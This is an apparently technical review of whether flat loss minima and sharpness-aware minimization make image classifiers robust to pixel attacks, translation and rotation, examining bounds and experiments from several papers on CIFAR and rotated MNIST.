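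The match is less exact in a convolutional network, where each layer applies the same small filters at every position. $D$ would usually need a different filter at each position, which no change to the shared filter can produce. Translation is a partial exception, because shifting the image by one pixel has the same effect as shifting the weights by one pixel inside every filter. But many filters are only three pixels wide, so the shift would push a column of weights outside the filter.

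### One weight change for many pictures

$D$ depends on both $x$ and $d$, so each picture needs its own weight change. Flatness measures how much the average loss over the training pictures rises when the same weight change is used for all of them. At a minimum of this loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual pictures can be large and cancel out.

Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and two training pictures, with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0$. Moving $w$ to 0.1 for both pictures raises the average by 0.005. Moving $w$ by 0.1 separately for each picture, in the direction that increases that picture's loss, raises the average by 0.105, which is 21 times as much.

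Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found this problem in a robustness certificate, a formula meant to guarantee that a changed input cannot raise the loss by more than a stated amount. The certificate relied on a flatness measure for the last layer and left out the gradients of individual examples. At an exact minimum of the training loss, it underestimated one increase in loss more than 210-fold.

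If the network fits every training picture exactly, each picture's own gradient is zero and nothing has to cancel. For this case, Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, proved that flatness does limit a network's sensitivity to its pixels. Their network has a single output $f(x)$ and learns with a squared-error loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's result, $W_1x$. The chain rule then gives two gradients:

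- With respect to the first layer's weights, the gradient is $g x^\top$, which has size $|g||x|$.
- With respect to the pixels, the gradient is $W_1^\top g$, which has size at most $\|W_1\||g|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the most by which the first layer can stretch a vector.

The pixel gradient is therefore at most $\|W_1\|/|x|$ times the weight gradient. When the fit is exact, the Hessian trace equals the average squared gradient with respect to all the weights, so

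$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\nabla_x f(x_i)|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i |x_i|^2}\;\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The bound depends heavily on the factor $\|W_1\|^2$. In the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)$ from the rescaling objection, the squared sensitivity at the training example is 1 at every minimum. The bound is $w_1^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$, about 10,000 at $(10, 0.1)$ and 1.0001 at $(0.1, 10)$. The last minimum is fifty times sharper than the first but has a tighter bound. A small trace therefore guarantees little unless the first layer's weights are also small.

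Ma and Ying also measured the two gradients in trained networks, one fully connected network on pictures of clothing and one convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Across learning rates and batch sizes, networks with small weight gradients tended to have small pixel gradients. This is decent evidence that the link holds in practice, but a gradient at a training picture describes only very small changes to that picture. (Zou and colleagues have a bound on out-of-distribution error that involves sharpness.)

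A single weight change can also have the same effect as altering every picture in the training set, if the same linear operation alters them all. If a matrix $A$ changes each picture's features from $\phi$ to $\phi + A\phi$, then changing the weights from $w$ to $w + wA$ gives the same output. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) builds its theory on this fact.

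Moving every picture one pixel to the right is a linear operation $T$ of this type. Because $W(Tx) = (WT)x$, moving the pictures has the same effect as changing the weights by $WT - W$, so the training loss at the new weights is exactly the loss on the moved training pictures. Robustness to this translation is thus flatness in the direction of $WT - W$, over the length of that change.

Matching a one-pixel shift of the image takes a large change in the weights, though. For one unit in a fully connected layer, the change is its pattern of weights moved by a pixel, minus the original pattern. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, that difference is about 1.4 times as large as the weights themselves. It is smaller if the pattern varies smoothly across the image. When each image moves in its own direction, as in a worst-case test, no single change in the weights can match all the shifts.

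### How large a one-pixel move is

If a white vertical bar, two pixels wide on a black background, moves one pixel to the right, one column turns from white to black and another from black to white. Two columns change and the bar fills two columns, so the change in pixel values is as large as the image itself ($|d| = |x|$). The change is smaller relative to the image when the bar is wider. For a width of $k$ pixels, the ratio $|d|/|x|$ is $\sqrt{2/k}$, which only falls to one half at eight pixels.

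The table compares this move with smaller changes to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The typical pixel value of 0.5 and the typical difference of 0.05 between neighbouring pixels are illustrative assumptions.

| Change | Size of the change | Size relative to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel attack in the main tests of Zhang and colleagues, on the photograph | 0.125 | 0.005 |
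| One-pixel move of the photograph | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| One-pixel move of the white bar | 13.9 | 1.00 |

If the first layer preserves the size of the change, so that $|Wd| = |d|$, the last column also gives the size of the matching weight change. For the pixel attack, this is a tenth of SAM's usual radius of 0.05. It is twice the radius for the moved photograph and twenty times the radius for the moved bar. If the loss kept rising quadratically, a weight change of twenty times the radius would raise the loss four hundred times as much as a change of one radius.

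Real first layers stretch and shrink their inputs, so these ratios are only a rough guide. A layer that responds weakly to the difference between the two bar positions would make $|Wd|$ small and the move harmless. SAM also uses only one perturbation per step, in the uphill direction for the whole batch, which need not correspond to a translation.

### Loss curvature and the input-output Jacobian

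Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the model gives the correct label, so Ma and Ying's result for squared error does not apply to them directly. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) look for a broader link in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*. They use the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. Its norm is the largest change in the outputs per unit of change in the image, for very small changes.

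MacDonald and colleagues start by observing that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian come mainly from one part of it, the Gauss-Newton matrix. Those eigenvalues depend on a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the Jacobians of all the later layers, so later layers that strongly amplify their inputs tend to raise both the sharpness and the sensitivity to pixels. They conclude that lowering the top eigenvalue should usually lower the Jacobian norm. They call this an ansatz, or working assumption, and say it is not rigorous.

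One weakness is that the sum omits the first layer's Jacobian, which affects how the network responds to pixels. Small networks that fit a curve through eight points illustrate this. Some start from settings that lead to a jagged curve and others from settings that lead to a smooth one. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Network and fit | Jacobian norm | Top Hessian eigenvalue | First-layer weight norm |
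|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian units, jagged | 327 | 13,518 | 9.09 |
| Gaussian units, smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.56 |
| Relu units, jagged | 122 | 14,211 | 9.61 |
| Relu units, smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.56 |

The smooth networks are flatter with relu units, as the ansatz predicts, but sharper with Gaussian units, even though the smooth Gaussian networks are about four times less sensitive to their input than the jagged ones. The runs vary a lot (the Jacobian norm of 327 has a standard deviation of 183), so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, multiplying the eigenvalue by the squared first-layer norm, a measure loosely based on Ma and Ying's bound, puts the Gaussian networks in the expected order, with about 1.1 million for the jagged ones and 5,800 for the smooth ones.

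The larger experiments used the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MacDonald and colleagues varied the strength of four techniques: SAM, label smoothing (which trains towards slightly less certain labels), mixup (which blends pairs of training pictures) and augmentation with random crops and mirror images. After training, they measured the top Hessian eigenvalue, the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test loss).

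The Jacobian norm tracked the generalisation gap better than sharpness did. All four techniques lowered the Jacobian norm, at least at first, but only SAM lowered the sharpness. Random crops could therefore make a network less sensitive to changes in the input pixels without leading it to a flatter minimum, although *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) relates the benefits of augmentation to flatness.

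The Jacobian norm doesn't always track the generalisation gap either. For ResNet18 at the highest learning rate, larger batches gave a smaller Jacobian norm but a larger generalisation gap. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian varies more between training images in this case, so its values at those images are a poor guide to its values elsewhere. They tested only on unaltered images, so their results support just the first half of the argument, that flattening can reduce sensitivity to pixels. The results don't show whether that reduction helps with translation.

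### SAM against small pixel changes

Zhang and colleagues tested that sensitivity directly. They trained an 18-layer residual network and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of methods for finding pixel changes that make a network mislabel pictures. The total size of the change to a picture was at most 32/255, or about 0.125. The table shows the percentage of test pictures the network labelled correctly without and with the attack, averaged over three runs.

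| Training | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 / 31.7 | 76.5 / 11.4 |
| Adam | 93.9 / 13.9 | 76.0 / 3.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 95.4 / 43.6 | 77.7 / 19.6 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 / 51.8 | 78.7 / 25.4 |
| Adversarial training | 89.2 / 84.8 | 64.2 / 57.5 |

The gain from SAM is real and fairly large. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a radius of 0.4 raised accuracy under attack by 20 points over SGD. Clean accuracy barely changed, so it can't explain the gain. The paper's headline comparison, from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, is less fair because the baseline is Adam, another common training method, which did worse than SGD. Against SGD, the gain is 14 points.

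All the radii are at least twice the default of 0.05, and accuracy under attack generally rose with the radius, so SAM may well protect less at its default setting. The effect also depends on the network. SAM raised accuracy under attack only from 39.6% to 42.0% on a wider residual network, and from 21.3% to 24.2% on DeiT, an image transformer.

Adversarial training protects far better than SAM. The version in the table allowed pixel changes four times as large as those in the test, which greatly lowered clean accuracy. A milder version on CIFAR-100, with changes half as large as those in the test, scored 74.3% on clean pictures and 57.9% under attack. That is 4.4 points lower than SAM at radius 0.4 on clean pictures and 32.5 points higher under attack. For someone who cares mainly about small pixel changes, SAM looks like a poor substitute, though it doesn't lower clean accuracy.

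Flatness and this kind of robustness are also correlated among networks that already use adversarial training, with a coefficient of 0.85 in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021). But flatness there refers to the loss on attacked pictures, not the ordinary training loss. Some activation functions also made the networks flatter without clearly making them more robust.

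### From pixel noise to translation and rotation

A network can resist every small pixel change and still fail when the picture moves. For example, a classifier could store a picture of the two-pixel bar at every position, label these pictures "odd" and "even" in turn, and give any new picture the label of the closest stored one. Moving the bar by one pixel would then always change the label. But in a grey picture with 32 rows, pictures of neighbouring positions are a distance of 8 apart, so a pixel change must be larger than 4 to alter the label of a stored picture. That is more than thirty times the limit in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

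A classifier can also be robust to shifts but sensitive to small changes in pixel values. For example, one that only checks whether the average brightness exceeds a threshold gives the same answer wherever the bar is in the image. But if the average is close to the threshold, brightening the whole image by a barely visible amount changes the predicted label.

The Jacobian describes how the network responds to very small changes in the original picture's pixels, but shifting an object can change those pixels a lot. If the picture shows a bar and the bar moves, the straight path in pixel space between the old and new pictures passes through blends in which both bars are partly visible, and the Jacobian may be quite different there. Rotation raises the same problem, since even 5 degrees moves the edge of a 32-pixel picture by more than a pixel.

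Petzka and colleagues' theory splits the error on new pictures into the training error, the rise in loss close to the training pictures, and a term for how well those surroundings represent the new pictures. Flatness controls only the rise in loss, and only if the correct label stays constant near the training pictures. It therefore doesn't control the error on moved pictures that land far from all the training pictures in the features the network uses.

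The experimental evidence is mixed. As noted earlier, the CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained to withstand pixel attacks did slightly worse than a standard one on randomly rotated and translated pictures. But Zhang and colleagues tested StAdv, an attack that bends a picture by displacing its pixels slightly. On CIFAR-10, SAM with radius 0.4 raised accuracy under StAdv from 35.2% to 54.9%, and adversarial training against pixel changes raised it to about 80%. Both methods can therefore protect against small local distortions, but StAdv does not shift or rotate the whole picture.

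### Measuring curvature in the picture

If sensitivity to the picture is what matters, one could measure or penalise it directly, without considering the weights. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposes a measure of input curvature, meaning how the slope changes as the picture changes. The curvature rate is how fast the logarithm of the size of repeated derivatives with respect to the input (the slope, the slope of the slope, and so on) grows from one order to the next. For a wave $\sin(\omega x)$ it is $\log\omega$, so a function that oscillates rapidly has a high rate.

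The curvature rate avoids the rescaling objection because it stays the same when the weights change but the function does not. However, it measures growth and ignores overall size, so $f$ and $100f$ have the same curvature rate even though $100f$ responds a hundred times as strongly to every change in the input.

The experiments are small. Poschl first used Two Moons, a toy problem in which the network separates points on two interlocking crescents. Among 40 networks trained on clean labels, the curvature rate had no detectable relation to test error. Poschl then made 30% of the labels wrong. Adding a penalty on input derivatives made the function smoother, lowering the rate from 1.59 to 0.94, but test error hardly changed, going from 32.25% to 32.47%.

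Poschl compared the penalty with SAM on MNIST, using three runs of each. Accuracy was 99.31% with SAM and 99.27% with the penalty, a difference small enough to be chance. For telling 4 from 9, the curvature rate was −2.37 with SAM and −3.28 with the penalty, so the penalised networks responded more smoothly to the image. Their predicted probabilities also matched their accuracy a little better, but training took 646 seconds with the penalty and 235 with SAM. The comparison doesn't include a network with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether SAM lowered input curvature.

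Smoother networks are not always more accurate either. When Poschl trained on MNIST with more and more wrong labels, the networks with lower curvature rates had higher test error, with a correlation of −0.91. The wrong labels probably caused both, so this correlation is weak evidence about the effect of smoothing itself. More direct evidence comes from MNIST with 20% wrong labels, where a strong penalty on the slope alone cut accuracy to 89.4%, while the same penalty on the second derivative alone left it at 95.4%. Poschl ran no tests on moved or rotated digits and leaves robustness to future work.

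### Flat networks that classify badly

A classifier that gives the same output for every picture is invariant to translation and rotation, and can be extremely flat. Suppose we add a third weight to the earlier example, so that $f(x) = w_3\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x))$, and set all three weights to zero. The output is then zero for every picture, and every entry of the Hessian is zero. The worst weight change of size 0.05 raises the loss by 0.000024, about a hundredth of the increase at the point $(1, 1)$ of the two-weight network.

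This network is useless, and it is not a flat minimum, because its training loss is high. SAM and curvature penalties still include the ordinary loss, which normally keeps training away from such networks. But the more weight a method puts on flatness, the more accuracy it may lose.

A network can also become flat by reaching a very low training loss, without becoming more robust. Suppose a two-class network scores the right class 2 higher than the wrong one. The second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this gap is about 0.105. Multiplying the last layer by five widens the gap to 10 and cuts the second derivative to 0.000045. The weights in earlier layers now affect the gap five times as strongly, which alone would multiply the loss's curvature with respect to those weights by 25. The drop in the second derivative is much larger, so the curvature still falls about ninetyfold,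 even though the network's predicted labels stay the same.

Ordinary training can have this result if nothing limits the size of the weights. When MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet18 without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, the training loss and the sharpness both fell almost to zero, while the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap stayed relatively large. With weight decay, the networks reached sharper minima but did better on new images.

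## Measured sharpness and accuracy on rotated digits

In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on handwritten digits at five angles and tested them at a sixth. The flatter networks tended to be more accurate at the new angle. Zou and colleagues also proved two theorems meant to explain this result, but the theorems have little bearing on the experiment.

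### A bound on the loss under distribution shift

The first theorem limits how high the loss can be on changed data. Let $\hat L_S$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples and $L_T$ the expected loss on the changed data. Divide all possible labelled pictures into $K$ cells. The robustness constant $\epsilon$ is the most by which the loss on a new example can differ from the loss on a training example in the same cell. If the loss never exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

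$$L_T \le \hat L_S + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the training data and the changed data. It is the absolute difference between the share of training examples and the share of changed examples in each cell, added up over all cells. If the training data split evenly between two cells and the changed data split 80 to 20, then $d = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. The formula's last term allows for chance in drawing the samples.

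If a change moves each picture only within its own cell, $d$ is zero. The bound also doesn't grow with the number of weights, unlike the older bound that Zou and colleagues compare it with.

For rotated digits, the cells are hard to choose. If they are small, a digit and its rotated copy fall in different cells, so $d$ can approach its maximum of 2, and the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss. Cells large enough to hold a digit at every angle can reduce $d$ to zero, but then $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the rise in loss when a digit rotates, which is what we wanted to predict.

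The sampling term is also large. *HMOE* (2022) lists 70,000 pictures across all six angles, which leaves about 58,000 for training on five of them. With $\delta = 0.05$, the term is $0.46M$ for 1,000 cells and $0.037M$ even for a single cell. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $M$ is 1 and the single-cell term is 3.7 percentage points, so the bound couldn't separate a network with a 1% error rate from one with a 4% error rate.

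The figure of 1,000 cells comes from another experiment by Zou and colleagues, on artificial data with 500 training points. For that experiment, the formula gives a sampling term of about $5M$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. Their bound improves on the older one because it stayed level as the model grew, while the older one kept rising. But a bound above $M$ gives no information about the loss.

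### From robustness to sharpness

Nobody can compute $\epsilon$ from the training pictures alone, since it depends on pictures the network hasn't seen. The second theorem replaces it with a measure of sharpness adapted from Petzka and colleagues, the squared length of the weights times the Hessian trace:

$$\kappa = |w|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of relu units. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the last layer's weights, $w$. Leaving out a term that becomes small when the hidden layer is very wide, the result is

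$$\epsilon \le \frac{r^2}{2}\left(n'\kappa + \tfrac{4}{3}Lr\right).$$

In every cell, the distance between the training example with the highest loss and the point with the lowest loss is at most $r$. $L$ limits how quickly the input curvature changes inside a cell, and $n'$ is a factor that can be as large as the number of training examples.

The reasoning resembles Ma and Ying's. Moving a distance $r$ away from the lowest-loss point raises the loss by about half the input curvature times $r^2$. In this network, the input curvature and the curvature in the weights depend on the same active hidden units, but the input curvature also grows with $|w|^2$. Multiplying the trace by $|w|^2$ accounts for this growth. The factor $n'$ is needed because the trace is an average over the training examples, while the bound must hold for the worst one.

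The factor $|w|^2$ also helps with the rescaling objection, provided one computes $\kappa$ for a single layer. Take the earlier network $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)$ and treat only $w_2$ as trainable. At the training example, the trace is $w_1^2$ and $\kappa = w_1^2w_2^2$, which is 1 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. Applying the formula to both weights together instead gives a $\kappa$ of 4 at the first point and about 10,000 at the second.

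One step of the proof looks wrong. $\epsilon$ should cover new pictures whose loss may be higher than that of every training example in their cell, but the proof compares only the worst training example with the lowest-loss point. If every training example sits almost exactly at the lowest-loss point of its cell, as it might in a network that fits its training data perfectly, $r$ can be close to zero. The theorem then puts $\epsilon$ close to zero too, however badly the network does on the other pictures in the cell.

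Defining $r$ as the distance to the farthest picture in the cell seems to fix this, but the bound grows with $r^2$, and $r$ is large for a cell that contains a digit and its rotated copies. Rotating a digit moves its white strokes across a black background, which changes many pixels completely.

The theorem also holds only with a certain probability over the random first layer, and that probability depends on the scale of the pixel values. If the squared pixel values average $k$, the proof guarantees a probability of about $1 - \sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$ for images with many pixels. This probability is 80% at $k = 16$ but only 20% at $k = 1$, the highest average possible when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

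### The ridge regression example

Zou and colleagues illustrate the theory with ridge regression, which fits a linear rule $\theta$ to data with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on large coefficients. They drew 50 training points from a known rule $\theta_0$, then tested the fitted rule against answers from rules rotated away from $\theta_0$ by increasing angles. The test loss rose with the angle and peaked near 180 degrees. With a larger $\beta$, the loss rose less and $\kappa$ was lower.

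The "rotation" in this regression changes the right answers but keeps the distribution of inputs the same. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model recognises an altered input, such as a rotated photograph of a dog, for which the right answer stays the same.

A simplified version shows where the gain comes from. Suppose there is plenty of data, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and $\theta_0$ has length 1. The fitted rule is then $c\,\theta_0$ with $c = 1/(1+\beta)$, and its expected squared error against a rule at angle $\alpha$ is $1 + c^2 - 2c\cos\alpha$.

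| Penalty | Error at 0° | Error at 90° | Error at 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| $\beta$ without limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalised rule does better beyond about 41 degrees because its predictions are closer to zero, so they are less wrong when the correct answers reverse. With an unlimited penalty, the rule predicts zero at every angle. Zou and colleagues likewise found that the model fitted poorly once $\beta$ exceeded 4.

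In this version, with $p$ inputs, the Hessian trace rises from $p$ at $\beta = 0$ to $2p$ at $\beta = 1$, so the penalised minimum is sharper by that measure. But $\kappa$ falls from $p$ to $p/2$, because the squared length of the coefficients falls to a quarter of its original value. The example is therefore at least as much about small weights as about flatness.

### Six angles, one held out

For the digits, Zou and colleagues followed the procedure of DomainBed, a software suite from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). DomainBed tests classifiers on kinds of data missing from their training set. Its RotatedMNIST dataset contains digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. Each run holds out one angle for testing and trains on the other five.

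The researchers used a four-layer fully connected network, which made sharpness easier to compute, and trained it with SWAD, mixup, ERM and GroupDRO. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training on the pictures from all five angles together, while GroupDRO gives more weight to the angles on which the network currently does worst.

Zou and colleagues ran each method with six random seeds, then plotted each network's sharpness on the training images against its accuracy on the held-out angle. The main plot combines the runs that held out 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, for a total of 96 networks if it includes every run. Flatter networks tended to be more accurate, and Zou and colleagues call this trend clear.

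Their appendix has a second set of results with 12 seeds per method. The methods were ERM with weight averaging (SWA), GroupDRO and CORAL, which trains a network to have similar internal statistics at every angle. The networks had three layers and trained for 5,000 steps without weight decay. This time Zou and colleagues plot each method separately at each of the six angles, and they report that accuracy falls as sharpness rises in every plot.

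The separate plots are better evidence than the combined one because each compares networks with the same training angles and method. These runs differ only in their seed, so differences in learning rate or training data can't explain a pattern among them. But the text includes no correlation coefficients for either set of results, and no figure for the accuracy gap between the flattest and sharpest networks. A plot of twelve points can also show a slope by chance.

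### Between the training angles and beyond them

A network tested at 30 degrees has been trained on digits at 15 and 45 degrees, so it only has to interpolate between them. A network tested at 0 or 75 degrees has been trained only on angles to one side, so it has to extrapolate. Published DomainBed results show how much harder extrapolation is. The table gives percentage accuracy by held-out angle. The last row is from *Moment Alignment* (2025), and the others are from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

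| Training method | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2020 | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
| GroupDRO, 2020 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Mixup, 2020 | 96.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.6 |
| ERM, 2025 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

Accuracy is about 99% at the four middle angles and two to four points lower at the ends. The standard MNIST network that Engstrom and colleagues trained got 99.3% on unaltered digits, so for networks like those in the table, holding out a middle angle barely lowers accuracy. Zou and colleagues' main plot shows the four middle angles, where there is little loss from rotation to prevent.

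Accuracy at the middle angles mostly reflects ordinary accuracy on new digits. The dataset has 70,000 pictures, the same number as MNIST, so each digit seems to appear at only one angle, which makes the digits at the held-out angle new to the network as well as rotated. A flat network could score higher just because it reads new digits better. Accuracy on new digits at the training angles would help rule this out, but Zou and colleagues don't report it.

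The differences at the middle angles may also be too small to interpret. Each angle has about 11,700 digits, so the standard error for a network with 99% accuracy is 0.09 percentage points. The three methods from 2020 differ by at most 0.2 points at the middle angles. The accuracy of Zou and colleagues' fully connected networks may have varied more than this.

That makes the appendix plots for 0 and 75 degrees the most relevant part of the experiment, since the networks' accuracy can still fall at those angles. But these networks had already trained on five angles, which is a strong form of augmentation. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that augmentation covering a wider range around each picture leads to flatter minima and a tighter bound on the error under distribution shift. The experiment doesn't test whether flatness helps a network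 trained only on upright digits.

Methods that use curvature in other ways haven't improved accuracy much on these data. *Moment Alignment* tested CMA, which is meant to make the gradients and Hessians of the loss similar across the training angles. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% over the six held-out angles, the same as ERM's. But CMA matches curvature between angles and doesn't necessarily lower it, so this result is only weak evidence about flatness.

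### Other explanations for the correlation

Different training methods produce features on different scales, which changes the measured sharpness, so Zou and colleagues aligned the scales before plotting several methods together. This is a reasonable way to check whether flatter runs of the same method do better, but it means the plot can't be used to compare methods.

Suppose method A produces three networks with sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and accuracy 97.2%, 97.0% and 96.8%, while method B produces three with sharpness 10, 20 and 30 and accuracy 98.2%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Within each method, the flatter networks are more accurate, but B's networks are both sharper and more accurate than A's. Dividing B's sharpness by ten puts both methods on the same scale, and accuracy then falls as sharpness rises in the combined plot. So the main plot can't show whether a method that seeks flat minima, such as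 SWAD, beats ordinary training on rotated digits.

Differences in how far training got could produce the correlation among runs of a single method. A run that reaches a lower training loss can be flatter for that reason alone, and it may also have learned the digits better. The factor $|w|^2$ doesn't remove this problem, since $\kappa$ for the last layer still falls about ninetyfold in the earlier example where that layer is multiplied by five. The appendix runs used no weight decay, so nothing limited the networks' confidence. Comparing networks with equal training loss would be a fairly simple check, but Zou and colleagues don't report one.

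Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in two other image datasets. On Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, they trained 18 networks and tested them on a hospital left out of training. On PACS, which has seven kinds of object in four visual styles, they trained 60 networks for each held-out style. Flatter networks did better on the new data in both datasets, which suggests that the correlation isn't peculiar to digits. However, these networks differed in their training settings as well as their seeds, so more factors could have affected both sharpness and accuracy. Zou and colleagues also measured sharpness only in the last layer.

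Zou and colleagues overstate the digit results when they write that these verify their bound. The sharpness theorem covers a network with one trained layer, while the networks in the experiment had three or four. An upper bound also doesn't rank models by their actual loss. If one network has a bound of 0.5 and an actual loss of 0.02, and another has a bound of 0.3 and an actual loss of 0.04, both satisfy the theorem, but the one with the lower bound has the higher loss. The theorem could therefore hold even if the correlation ran the other way, though the correlation is interesting regardless of the theorem.

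Petzka and colleagues' theory doesn't fill the gap, because it requires training data that represent the new data well. Holding out an angle deliberately makes the training data less representative, most of all at 0 and 75 degrees.

### Later work

A search of arXiv papers from January 2025 onwards found no replication or criticism of the rotated-digit experiment. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) still described SAM as understudied under distribution shift.

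Some newer papers question the general approach. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds that, for the networks and data it studies, a guarantee covering every minimum with a Hessian trace below some limit becomes vacuous once the limit is too high. That result concerns the plain trace and ordinary new data, so it applies to $\kappa$ and rotated digits only by analogy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that sharper minima can accompany better robustness, which would be hard to reconcile with a general rule that flatter is better.

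*DGSAM* (2025) raises a problem with measuring sharpness on all the training data at once. A change in the weights may raise the loss on digits rotated by 15 degrees and lower it on digits rotated by 60 degrees, so the combined loss barely changes. The network then looks flat even though it is sensitive at each angle, which *DGSAM* calls a fake flat minimum. Zou and colleagues computed sharpness over all the training angles together, so some of their flat networks could be at fake flat minima. Measuring $\kappa$ separately at each training angle would show whether any were, and whether the networks that are flat at every angle are more accurate at the held-out angle.

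## Sharpness-aware training on digits rotated by 60 degrees

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained the same network with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) on upright digits, then tested both versions on digits rotated by 60 degrees. SAM raised accuracy only from 25.26% to 26.10%, a difference small enough to be chance. By comparison, they report that SAM improves accuracy by 4.76% on average over four datasets.

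### The rotation and colour results

Schapiro and Zhao used a network with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it with Adam alone, with SAM, and with seven variants of SAM, for 100 passes through the data each time. SAM relies on an ordinary optimiser for its downhill steps, and they used Adam for this too.

Schapiro and Zhao trained their networks only on upright digits, whereas Zou and colleagues trained on five angles and tested on a sixth. As Schapiro and Zhao describe it, the test set consists of the 50,000 training digits, each turned by 60 degrees, so a network can't score higher just because it reads unfamiliar handwriting better. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) has the same design with an angle of 45 degrees. Schapiro and Zhao's test digits may instead have come from MNIST's separate test set, because they say they use the datasets of *Understanding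 Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), which took its rotated digits from there.

The table gives the percentage of correct labels on the rotated digits and on a second test set of upright digits with 1 added to every pixel value.

| Method | How it differs from SAM | Rotation | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No perturbation | 25.26 ± 1.79 | 84.97 ± 4.87 |
| SAM | – | 26.10 ± 0.90 | 93.88 ± 1.53 |
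| ASAM | Scales the perturbation to the size of each weight | 26.09 ± 0.07 | 93.65 ± 1.18 |
| FisherSAM | Moves weights with large gradients less | 27.23 ± 1.47 | 96.53 ± 0.36 |
| K-SAM | Uses only the half of each batch with the highest loss | 26.01 ± 1.98 | 95.36 ± 0.11 |
| LookSAM | Computes the second gradient only every fifth step | 25.82 ± 2.00 | 96.34 ± 0.37 |
| FriendlySAM | Removes the average gradient from the perturbation | 26.80 ± 0.73 | 95.61 ± 0.96 |
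| ESAM | Perturbs some weights and uses some examples | 25.80 ± 1.13 | 95.67 ± 1.30 |
| NoSAM | Perturbs only the normalisation layers | 24.81 ± 2.39 | 95.27 ± 0.56 |

All nine methods fail badly on the rotated digits. Random guessing would score about 10%, and a network that recognised every zero, which looks much the same at any angle, but guessed on the rest would score about 19%. The digits are still readable at this angle, since the ordinary networks in *Moment Alignment* scored 98.9% at 60 degrees after training on the other five angles.

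Schapiro and Zhao don't give accuracy on upright digits, so the exact loss from rotation is unknown. It is probably about 74 points with either method, since a small convolutional network in *LightSAM* (2025) scored 99.41% on upright digits with Adam and 99.37% with SAM.

By contrast, SAM beats Adam by 8.9 points on the colour shift, which raises every pixel by 1 without moving the strokes. The shift adds the same amount to a given filter's output almost everywhere in the picture, so the first layer responds as if each filter's bias, the constant added to its output, had changed. The same bias changes match the colour shift for every picture, whereas no change to a shared filter can reproduce a rotation. That might be why SAM does better on colour, although the bias changes needed could be much larger than the perturbations SAM trains with.

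### What the averages contain

The 4.76% is an average of relative gains, each calculated by dividing the gain in percentage points by Adam's accuracy. Two of the four datasets don't contain digits. Covertype is a table of measurements used to predict the type of forest at a location, and Portraits contains old photographs of students that the network classifies by gender.

| Dataset | Adam | SAM | Gain in points | Relative gain |
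|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 25.26 | 26.10 | 0.84 | 3.3% |
| Colour-shifted digits | 84.97 | 93.88 | 8.91 | 10.5% |
| Covertype | 69.75 | 72.31 | 2.56 | 3.7% |
| Portraits | 86.43 | 87.77 | 1.34 | 1.6% |
| Average | 66.60 | 70.02 | 3.41 | 4.8% |

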